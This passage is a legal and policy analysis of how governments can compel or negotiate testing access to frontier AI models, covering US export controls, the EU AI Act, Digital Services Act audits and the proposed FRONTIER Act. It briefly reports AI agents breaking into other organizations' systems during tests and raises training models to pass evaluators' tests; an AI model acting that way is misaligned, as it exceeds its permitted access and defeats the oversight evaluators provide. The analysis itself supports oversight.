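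Commerce would probably reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers, so access amounts to a slow release of the technology. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can sometimes recover a program's source code from its machine-readable version, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude the machine-readable version. Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government, that some individual answers, such as the information needed to build a cyberweapon, could count as controlled technology. That might justify controlling those answers, but to justify cutting off every foreign user, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block such answers.

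The courts have not resolved any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company whose developers in Canada had lost access to Fable, sued on June 23. It argued that the directive exceeded the export statute and interfered with its contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's lawyers. The 2018 Act also exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary procedure for challenging agencies in court, so a future challenger would have to show that Commerce had gone beyond the statute or violated the Constitution.

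### Statutes that might compel access

Even if the directive was lawful, it only stopped Anthropic from supplying its models to certain people. Export control does not let Commerce order a developer to supply a model to CAISI. But Commerce could offer a developer an export license on condition that CAISI tests the model first. The developer could refuse the test, but it would then lose its foreign customers and, in practice, perhaps all its customers.

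The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the most obvious legal basis for a direct order. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (since revoked) used the Act's Title VII, which lets the government gather information from companies, to require developers of the largest models to report on their training plans, their security and the results of their own safety tests. It did not require developers to let government testers use the models.

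A president could try to go further, because Title VII also allows inspection of a company's property, and a model is arguably property. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) doubt that this would work. They describe Title VII as provisions for administering the Act, which officials normally use to find weak points in defense supply chains. Compulsory testing of every new frontier model would be much more ambitious than anything Title VII seems written for.

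Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to accept and prioritize contracts needed for national defense. The government might use it to buy access to a model that is already on sale. Title I would be less useful before a model's release, since the regulations generally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. Most of the Act also expires unless Congress periodically renews it.

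The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is a worse fit, because an American agency's test of an American company's model may involve no foreign transaction. The Act also bars the president from restricting trade in "informational materials," which might include a model's answers. Ball and Frazier quickly dismiss both this Act and the Communications Act of 1934. They conclude that the president probably cannot compel testing under existing law, but that developers have good reasons to volunteer, including the hope of avoiding a mandate.

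### When a request becomes a threat

Officials may ask for things they cannot order. American courts have had to decide, mostly in free speech cases, when such a request is really an order.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held unconstitutional a Rhode Island scheme to protect young people from corrupting literature. A state commission, which had no power to ban books, sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited soon afterward to ask what they had done about the list. One distributor stopped taking orders for the listed books and returned unsold copies. The state argued that he had been free to ignore the commission's advice. The Court disagreed, observing that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled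 threats" of prosecution.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) involved a much more powerful official, Maria Vullo, who regulated insurance companies in New York. According to the NRA, she told executives at Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing its unrelated violations of insurance law if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Vullo could investigate real violations and criticize the NRA harshly, but she could not use her power over insurers to punish the NRA for its views. Courts consider factors such as the official's wording and tone, whether she has regulatory authority, whether the listener took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences for refusing.

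A developer could use this reasoning, but *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect speech, and a request to test a model for hacking skills does not obviously suppress speech. A request to hold back a model's release might, if the law treats the model or its answers as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

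*Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), a search case, is closer to testing. Officers told a woman that they had a warrant to search her house, and she told them to go ahead. The prosecution later relied on her consent instead of any warrant. The Supreme Court held that she had not consented, because she had only given way to a claim of legal authority. If CAISI's director falsely told a developer that the law required it to reopen a test, the developer's compliance might likewise not count as consent. Telling the developer truthfully what another agency could lawfully do is different. Lower courts often accept consent given after police said they would apply for a warrant, provided that they had grounds to get one.

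### Conditions on benefits

The government also influences companies by offering them benefits. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, it may not withhold a benefit, even one that nobody is entitled to, because someone exercises a constitutional right. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), the Supreme Court applied this to a Texas college teacher who said he lost his job for criticizing the college's governing board. Because he had no tenure, the college could have let him go for many other reasons, but it could not do so because of his criticism.

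The government has more freedom when a condition only defines what it is paying for. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Congress could choose which programs to fund, but it could not use the money to control what the groups said outside those programs. By the same logic, an agency can more easily require testing of a model it is buying than require the supplier to change the output of all its other models.

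Whether the government can attach a condition to a permit depends partly on how the two are connected. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the water district offered a Florida landowner a permit to build on part of his wetlands if he shrank the project or paid for improvements to public land miles away. The Supreme Court held that such a demand must be related to the harm the project would cause and roughly proportionate to it. Courts have applied this rule mainly to land and might not extend it to export licenses. If they did, the government could fairly easily defend testing a model's cyber capabilities before licensing it for export, but would have more trouble defending a demand that the model express certain political views.

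### Four phone calls on day ten

Suppose that on day ten, after CAISI's tester has reported the power grid attack and the developer has closed the account, a senior official calls the developer's chief executive. The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by whether refusal would leave a person worse off than in the normal course of events. This distinction helps in judging the call, although people can disagree about what the normal course is.

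The official might say that the government will recommend the model to utilities and hospitals as soon as testing is finished. This is an offer, since a developer that declines loses only a favor. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) similarly describes the actual framework as relying on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces."

The official might instead say that the Energy Department will buy only models that have completed CAISI's tests. This is ordinary bargaining, because customers may set conditions for what they buy. Tillipman warns that such conditions can still become close to compulsory. Agencies can start by scoring tested products higher when awarding contracts and later refuse untested ones, and contractors can pass the requirement on to developers that never sell to the government directly. Federal security reviews of cloud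 services developed in much the same way, starting as guidance, then becoming a practical requirement and eventually a statute.

In a third version, the official says that the government will stop using the developer's products and bar its suppliers from using them too. The Defense Department did something like this early in 2026, when it designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after Dario Amodei refused to allow the use of Claude in autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Anthropic sued, arguing that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for its views on AI safety (OPB, *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label*, 2026). By June a court had temporarily blocked both the designation and a wider ban on federal use of Anthropic's products, though the litigation continued. A government that takes its business elsewhere is bargaining, but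 interfering with a company's sales to other customers because a negotiation failed is closer to punishment.

Finally, the official might say that Commerce will require a license for every foreign user unless CAISI gets its account back. This threat may be lawful. If the department believes the grid result makes the model dangerous and the export statute covers remote access, it can explain what it is considering and what would change its mind. If officials do not think the model is dangerous enough to restrict and only want the other twenty days of testing, they are using export control to get something Congress has not given them. The developer would find it hard to prove which was true.

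### Is it licensing in practice?

A licensing system forbids an activity until an official permits it. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has built one for frontier models without authority from Congress. Critics on both the left and the right make this charge. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as creating an involuntary preapproval system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the secret framework a "de facto licensing regime."

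The government can point to the disclaimer in the order and to the companies' conduct as evidence that consent is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic had been giving CAISI's predecessor access since 2024, long before anyone threatened them with export controls. Both praised the order when Trump signed it, and the companies briefed on the framework agreed to it. Frazier and Rozenshtein called the May draft about as modest a measure as the government could have written.

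The directive to Anthropic is also weaker evidence of compulsory testing than it first appears, because Anthropic had already let the government test Fable. By the officials' own account, they objected to Anthropic keeping the model on sale after they had asked it to stop. This suggests pressure over releases rather than testing, as does the GPT-5.6 episode, in which OpenAI waited nearly two weeks for the government's approval before a broad launch. OpenAI might have agreed to wait anyway, but it had just seen the government issue a directive to a competitor that had reportedly refused a request.

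The best evidence of pressure to accept the testing itself comes from Kessler. At a hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government had the authority to make the next developer come forward "voluntarily." Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway, according to S&P Global (2026). That pathway includes giving the government access before release. A developer's lawyer would have to take the remark seriously, given Kessler's position and what his bureau had done a month earlier. Kessler also said that CAISI, not his own bureau, had assessed Fable for the government. A developer that volunteers for CAISI's tests may therefore help produce the evidence for restricting its own model.

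"De facto licensing" thus fairly describes how the government handled releases in June and early July 2026. It is less certain that the phrase fits testing. No developer appears to have openly refused access under the framework, so nobody knows whether the bureau would act on Kessler's warning or whether a court would let it. The warning also matters less to a developer that publishes its weights, since the framework leaves out open models and the export rules generally do not cover published technology.

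Companies under this kind of pressure seldom go to court. In *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*, the distributors and insurers gave in, and the publishers and the NRA sued. Similarly, Anthropic complied with the June directive and negotiated, and one of its customers brought the case. In August, in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), five senators asked the administration what legal authority it had for requesting changes to a model when the alternative was an export control, whether it kept records of such requests, what notice a company would get, and how the company could appeal. A licensing statute would normally settle these matters in advance.

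## Access by legal power: the European Commission under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers most of the questions that the five senators put to the Trump administration. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a provider to open a general-purpose AI model to testing, and it can fine a provider that refuses. The Act sets out the grounds for such an order, what the order must contain and which court can review the fine. The Commission does not appear to have issued such an order yet.

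Before August, the Commission's access to models depended on developers offering it. In May, OpenAI had volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that access would become mandatory "where necessary" from August, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

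### How the Commission orders access

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model on either of two grounds. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the Board's approval.

The Commission may check whether a provider is complying with the Act if the documents and answers it has obtained under Article 91 are insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. This second ground covers only models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission does not have to ask for documents first under this ground, and the words "in particular" suggest that it need not wait for the panel either. If it suspected that a model could attack power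 grids, it would probably rely on this ground.

Before requesting access, the AI Office may, but need not, hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with providers "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where these are not enough.

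The request for access must state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. Under Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, in force since August 10, the Commission makes the request in a decision, and under the EU treaties a decision binds the company it names. A provider can apply for an extension before the deadline passes. It can also challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, but must comply in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

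Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to give access. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply, and consider that reply. The minimum was 14 days in the March draft, which CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) summarizes. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

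A single fine may not be enough to make a provider reopen an account. Under the Digital Markets Act, another EU law on technology companies, the Commission can charge a company for each day it fails to comply. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rules for setting the amount, but the sentence that creates the power covers only fines. The Commission might be able to fine the provider again if it still refused, but it would have to repeat the procedure.

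To test a model under Article 92, the AI Office needs the provider to enable access. The article does not let officials enter a data center and copy the weights, but the Office can inspect premises when it investigates certain AI systems, including those a provider builds on its own model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

### What the Commission can ask to see

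Under the implementing regulation, the European Commission can demand more access than METR's agreement with Anthropic allows, since that agreement excludes most of the model's architecture. The Commission can demand at least white-box access, which may include the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and alter the system's state while it runs. It may also demand every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and the regulation does not limit it to that.

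Several details address ways a provider could formally comply but still obstruct the test. The Commission can set minimum speeds, so that a provider cannot supply an account limited to one query a minute. It can also require the provider to stop logging the Commission's activity to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Otherwise the provider could use the logs to learn what the testers suspected, or to train the model to pass their tests. Access to the hosting infrastructure should also help testers confirm that the answers come from the model under investigation.

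The access must still be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. A provider could reasonably object to sharing its weights if the Commission only wanted to know whether the model refuses to write malware, since ordinary queries would show that. Objections will be harder to justify when the Commission is looking for hidden behavior.

The regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases before it opens formal proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market. There must be both a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the AI Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

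A provider could argue, as France did over the 1991 competition agreement, that the Commission has exceeded its powers here. The regulation rests on Articles 92 and 101, and neither mentions interim measures. An implementing regulation may add detail to legislation but not essential elements. The Commission would probably answer that Article 93 already lets it request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, so an interim order only lets it use an existing power earlier. No court has ruled on this.

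### Who tests on the Commission's behalf

The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. It can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list drawn up after such a call, or through a procurement procedure. It can also directly appoint any member of the scientific panel, which has 60 experts serving renewable two-year terms.

Experts must be independent of AI providers. To judge this, the Commission has to consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, any earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with the provider under investigation "or any other provider" over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract with Google could therefore count against an expert being considered to test an OpenAI model.

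This is awkward, because most people with experience of testing frontier models before release got it through an agreement with a developer. METR takes no money from Anthropic but has a contract with it. The scientific panel includes Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk, who has done research at METR. Both serve in a personal capacity, but OpenAI now has agreements with Apollo Research and METR. The Commission would lose some of the best-qualified testers if it excluded everyone in this position, but appointing them would give a provider an obvious ground for complaint.

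The regulation requires the Commission to take contracts into account, but a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A provider can submit reasoned objections to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if these "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. This high standard is presumably meant to stop providers from using objections to delay a test. The AI Office is still collecting views on a related problem. In its *Call for participants* (2026) for a January 2027 workshop on evaluators who work inside developers, the European Commission asks about cooling-off periods and rotating individual evaluators.

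Appointed experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain proper security for as long as they serve. The EU treaties also impose a duty of professional secrecy, which continues after the work ends. The Commission can dismiss an expert who fails to protect a provider's secrets.

An expert has no power over the provider and no claim against it, because the Commission issues the decision and the provider owes its duty to the Commission. If the provider denies her access, she can tell the AI Office, which decides whether to pursue a fine, agree to an extension or take no action. She has no right to publish and cannot sue for access, though METR perhaps could under its contract. But a provider gains little by excluding her, because the Commission can send someone else.

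### The power since August

The Commission began by sending providers formal requests for information in late August, under the title "Simple request for information," according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set of requests concerned security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

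OpenAI and Anthropic have received closer attention because their agents broke into other organizations' systems during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. It later asked for more. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists the subjects: the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and whether new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

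These requests may matter for access later, because the Commission can use the compliance ground in Article 92 only by showing that information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. Sparse answers to a formal request would show that, unlike sparse documents provided voluntarily. In November, several campaign groups, along with members of the European Parliament and researchers, urged EU leaders to support the next steps, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

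By early December no order for access to a model had become public, although the Commission could have issued one without announcing it. The Commission may not have been ready to use this power. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that it was still building secure environments for testing models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Virkkunen said the AI Office's safety unit had just over 40 people. The Commission may also have had political reasons to hold back. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* cites an unnamed EU official who admits that the EU might think twice before using its full powers against American companies whose technology Europe depends on.

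The power could still be having some effect, because providers know that the Commission can now insist on access, which should make them more willing to agree. The EU's cybersecurity agency started testing Mythos 5 in September, but talks had begun well before the new powers took effect, so it is hard to attribute the testing to them.

### Models that are not on the market

The European Commission's legal basis for ordering access is strongest when the provider already offers the model in the EU. But providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply with the Act, which limits what an evaluation of their compliance could find before then.

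The most dangerous period may come before release, while only the developer has the model. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had internally for six months before releasing it. He considers it an open question how far the Act covers models that a company uses only internally.

The argument against coverage starts with Article 2, which applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. It excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. In Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, similarly describes the Act as product legislation built around the moment when a product goes on sale.

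The Commission disagrees, and told Soares that providers' duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier has said that the Act applies from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. The Act gives the Commission's view some support, since providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. That duty would make little sense if the Act did not apply to a model until its release.

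Four members of the European Parliament read the Act more narrowly and warn that it does not apply to research, testing or development. One of them, Brando Benifei, led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, so his view of what the negotiators achieved deserves some weight, although a court would look mainly at the text. The exclusion for testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions," which the Act defines as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that escapes and breaks into a third party's servers is unlikely to fit that definition.

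Much probably depends on what the provider plans to do with the model. If it intends to release the model in Europe next month, the Commission can argue that the final tests are part of bringing a product to market. The Commission's guidelines also treat later versions built on the same pre-training run as the same model, so a provider that already sells one version in the EU would have trouble arguing that the next is outside the Commission's powers. But the guidelines are not legally binding, and this second argument doesn't work for a model trained from scratch.

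A model that will never go on sale is an even harder case. A recital in the Act's preamble says that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and nobody's rights are affected. The European Commission's *General FAQ* therefore treats a model as covered if it is used for internal processes that are essential to such a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. For example, writing most of the code for a company's next commercial model might count as essential, but sorting staff expense claims would not. A recital can guide how a court interprets the Act, but it cannot create a duty that is not in the articles.

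### Providers and governments outside the EU

Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers under the Act cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters. A provider from outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative there before it offers a model, and Article 92 lets the Commission turn to that representative for what it has requested.

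Collecting a fine is more difficult. The Commission can enforce it against assets in the member states, but American courts generally refuse to enforce other governments' penalties. If a provider has no European assets, losing the EU market is the better threat. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) mentions this sanction as well as fines. It would worry a company with millions of European subscribers much more than one that publishes its weights abroad and earns nothing in Europe. The Commission could at least download the second company's model and test its own copy.

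If a company keeps its model out of the EU altogether, the Commission has very little legal power to demand access to it. The Act covers some AI systems outside the EU whose output people use in the EU, but it has no equivalent rule for models.

A foreign government can also forbid what the Commission demands. In June, the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models shortly after the Commission had gained access to them, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. That access was voluntary, so Anthropic broke no European rule by ending it. If the Commission had required access through an Article 92 decision, Anthropic would have had to choose between US penalties and a European fine. The unnamed EU official accepted that the problem could arise again.

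The American prohibition would not cancel the European duty, but it might well excuse the provider from a fine, because Article 101 requires intention or negligence. American courts faced the reverse problem in *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), where Swiss law prohibited a Swiss company from handing over bank records. The Supreme Court accepted that a judge could order the company to produce them, but held that he should not have dismissed its case when it had tried in good faith to comply. European judges might reason similarly. On that reasoning, a provider would have a good defense if it had promptly applied for an American export license and been refused, but not if it had quietly encouraged the US government to prohibit the access.

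The Commission might get around a restriction on foreigners by appointing an American to test the model. The scientific panel has two American members, Miles Brundage and Michael Chen, and either could perhaps do the testing in the United States without a license. But if the results included controlled technical data, sending them to Brussels could itself be an export. Barring the model from the EU would have no effect under such a restriction, because the US government would already have blocked access there.

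### Day ten in Brussels

Suppose the tester who found the power grid attack is an expert appointed by the Commission, working under a decision that gives her thirty days with the model. If the developer closes her account on day ten, it must still give her the other twenty days, whether or not it consents. She reports the cutoff to the AI Office, which can tell the developer the same afternoon that it is in breach.

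The fine would come too late to affect the release, since the developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. Interim measures could be much faster. Shutting out the expert looks like an infringement, and an attack on a power grid is the kind of serious damage the regulation is meant to cover. If the regulation's interim powers are upheld in any legal challenge, the Commission could keep the model off the EU market while it sought the remaining access.

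The developer's best reply is that the model is not on the EU market yet, so the Commission had no right to order the test. It is weak if the model is a new version of one that Europeans already use, and fairly strong if the model is entirely new. A developer with a strong case would probably have challenged the decision in court when it arrived, before giving anyone access to the model.

The expert could not publish a warning herself, but the Commission could alert the national authorities responsible for electricity networks. It could probably describe the danger briefly without revealing any business secrets.

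The developer could also release the model everywhere except Europe. The Commission would then find it hard to insist on the other twenty days, even though someone in another country could still use the model to attack a European power grid.

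## Access by legal duty: laws that require developers to admit private evaluators

The European Commission can order a provider to open a model to testing, but it must decide case by case. Legislators can instead require every large developer to routinely admit a private evaluator.

Laws of this kind take three forms. Some require a company to hire an auditor, which it can do without showing the auditor much. Others also require the company to give the auditor whatever access the audit needs. A few let outside researchers request access themselves, so the company does not choose who examines it.

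New York City's experience suggests that requiring companies to hire an auditor can achieve little if the law requires nothing more. Since 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen job applicants with automated tools to obtain an independent bias audit and publish a summary. The tool's vendor often holds the data an auditor would need, but the law does not require the vendor to help. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports on the websites of only 18, although some of the others may not have used a covered tool.

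### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire outside auditors and give them access. It does not regulate frontier models as such, but it has been operating long enough to show how these requirements work.

Under Article 37, each of these companies must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks such as threats to elections. The company must answer the auditor's questions and provide access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, and no firm may audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

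The companies published their first audit reports in late 2024. Most had hired large accounting firms. The reports did not hide failings, partly because a negative conclusion on one duty makes the overall opinion negative. A company that gets a bad report has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not.

But some auditors declined to reach conclusions on duties that the Commission was already investigating, so their reports were least informative where concerns were greatest. It is also much easier for an accounting firm to check that a platform has a complaints system than to judge whether the platform has done enough to protect an election. An auditor of a frontier model would have the same difficulty judging whether the developer had done enough to prevent a cyberattack.

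### Researchers the platform did not choose

Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers seek internal data from the same companies. A researcher applies to a national regulator, usually the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. The researcher must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, be able to protect the data and promise to publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a data request, which the platform must fulfill.

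The platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to change the request, because it does not have the data or because sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must then suggest another way to meet the researcher's needs, and the regulator decides. A similar procedure could work for frontier developers, who raise the same objections to outside testing.

This route opened only in October 2025, after the Commission had adopted detailed rules, so there is little experience of it. An older, simpler right covers data already public on the platform. Researchers, including those at nonprofits, can use it without a regulator vetting them first. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this kind of access. Two months earlier it had reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok were making access too burdensome.

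Researchers may also be able to enforce the right to public data themselves. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, access to public posts before Germany's federal election. The court lifted the order that May because it no longer considered the case urgent enough for emergency relief, but it accepted that researchers could bring such a claim in Germany.

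Article 40 requires platforms to share data. A similar law for frontier models would have to require more, because testing a model takes computing power, time and often help from the developer's staff. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to such a law. Its signatories promise to give independent evaluators free access after release, but companies choose whether to sign.

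### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The main American proposal for private evaluation is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives in July.

Like California's SB 53, the bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Its auditing duties depend on the developer's size over the previous three years, counting affiliates:

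- A large frontier developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to hire an auditor every year.
- A very large frontier developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. It would also need a federally licensed "independent verification organization," or verifier.

A new official in the Commerce Department, the Under Secretary for AI Security, could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let developers train dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to those models.

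The annual auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own published safety framework. Frameworks under SB 53 can be vague, but here the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements, so the auditor would have something more definite to check.

The licensed verifier would have to judge whether the framework and the developer's other precautions were good enough, so a developer could follow its framework fully and still get a bad assessment. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing, in one of several ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. No established method exists for making that comparison, and two competent verifiers could reasonably disagree.

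### What the evaluators could see

Both kinds of evaluator would get timely access to the materials, records, personnel and systems "reasonably necessary" for their work. This is broader than OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, under which OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. The verifier's job also covers the developer's internal use of its models, so the verifier would have access whether or not the developer planned to release them.

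The bill is less clear about how deeply an evaluator could examine the model itself. The access provisions do not mention weights, fine-tuning or versions with the safeguards removed. The section on state law, by contrast, lists "model weights, training data, source code" among the things a state could no longer make developers share with auditors. A developer could argue that Congress would have named these items in the access provisions if it had meant to include them. The verifier would have a good reply, because "systems" and "all other information" are broad terms, and some dangers are hard to find without internal access. The Under Secretary could probably settle the question by regulation.

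The bill also does not set a minimum number of queries, an amount of computing or a length of time for testing. Goyal and colleagues argue that rules for auditors should consider data and computing together with access to the model, since more of one can sometimes make up for less of another.

Developers could impose security rules on their evaluators. They could forbid an annual auditor to take notes or remove documents, and require it to work on their premises. Restrictions on a licensed verifier would have to be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the verifier would have to describe in its report any material limits on its work.

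These provisions would probably have improved the investigation of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the main model involved. According to Goyal and colleagues, the break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, because that law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. The FRONTIER Act's definition includes loss of control of a model. After such an incident, the Under Secretary could order a very large developer to obtain a special assessment, and the verifier could ask for access to the model.

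### Reports and redactions

A licensed verifier would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over the finished report's wording before the government saw it. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it was addressing any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether those steps were adequate.

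The public would depend more on the developer, which would publish the report after redacting trade secrets and other sensitive material. If the Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, the Under Secretary would review it. The bill gives the verifier no right to start that review or to publish its own version. METR's contract with Anthropic is better in this respect because it lets METR publish its findings and object publicly to a redaction. A verifier could try to negotiate similar terms, but the developer would have no duty to agree.

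The FRONTIER Act would give employees little new protection for talking to a verifier. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Employees could use the bill's confidential channel to report critical safety incidents, but a developer can break the law without causing one. The bill also does not forbid retaliation, so an employee in the position of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed would have to rely on other laws.

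### If the developer locks the verifier out

Suppose the tester who found the power grid attack works for a licensed verifier, and the developer closes the tester's account on day ten. If the verifier still reasonably needs access to the model for its assessment, the developer is breaking the law.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so twenty days of violation could bring penalties of up to $20 million. A very large developer could afford that, but a court could also order it to restore access. The US attorney general or a participating state attorney general would have to bring the case, so the verifier could ask a participating state to sue if the federal government declines.

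The verifier could report the violation to these officials but could not sue under the Act, because the bill gives it no right to do so and federal courts rarely infer one. It might still be able to sue the developer for breach of their contract. The bill does not expressly prevent the developer from switching to another licensed verifier, although regulations could restrict this.

If the verifier concluded that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's release for up to 45 days under a provisional order, and for renewable periods of 90 days under a final one. Violating either order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to up to ten years in prison.

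Otherwise, the developer could release the model on schedule. The bill requires continuing assessment but does not make a developer wait for a verifier to finish testing each new model.

The emergency power would also restrict the government, because it would become the only way for federal officials, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that received a directive like the one sent to Anthropic in June could ask a court to block it. The Commerce Department might answer that it acted for a different reason, such as keeping technology away from foreign military intelligence.

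### Licensing the verifiers

Developers would choose their own verifiers and presumably pay them. The bill tries to limit the resulting conflict of interest by licensing verifiers. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, disclose their funding and submit a plan for assessing developers.

A verifier could lose its license if a model it had assessed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems, and perhaps to exaggerate some. However, the bill protects them from legal claims over catastrophic harm, except when their willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury.

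There could also be too few verifiers. Amuse on X, a conservative newsletter, warns that a few approved firms with long waiting lists could slow down the industry, and that large companies would bear the delay more easily than small ones. It proposes publishing waiting times and letting developers take valid evidence from one verifier to another. The bill reduces this risk for small companies by requiring licensed verifiers only for very large developers, but even those few might compete for the same experts.

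The licensing system might also never start. Very large developers would not have to hire a verifier until the Under Secretary had licensed one with room for a client, and they would then normally have a year to do so. An administration that disliked the law could delay the first license. A commentary titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* contrasts the Under Secretary's long list of duties with the single sentence that establishes the position. The bill also provides no general funding for the office, although developers would pay fees to cover the cost of registering them.

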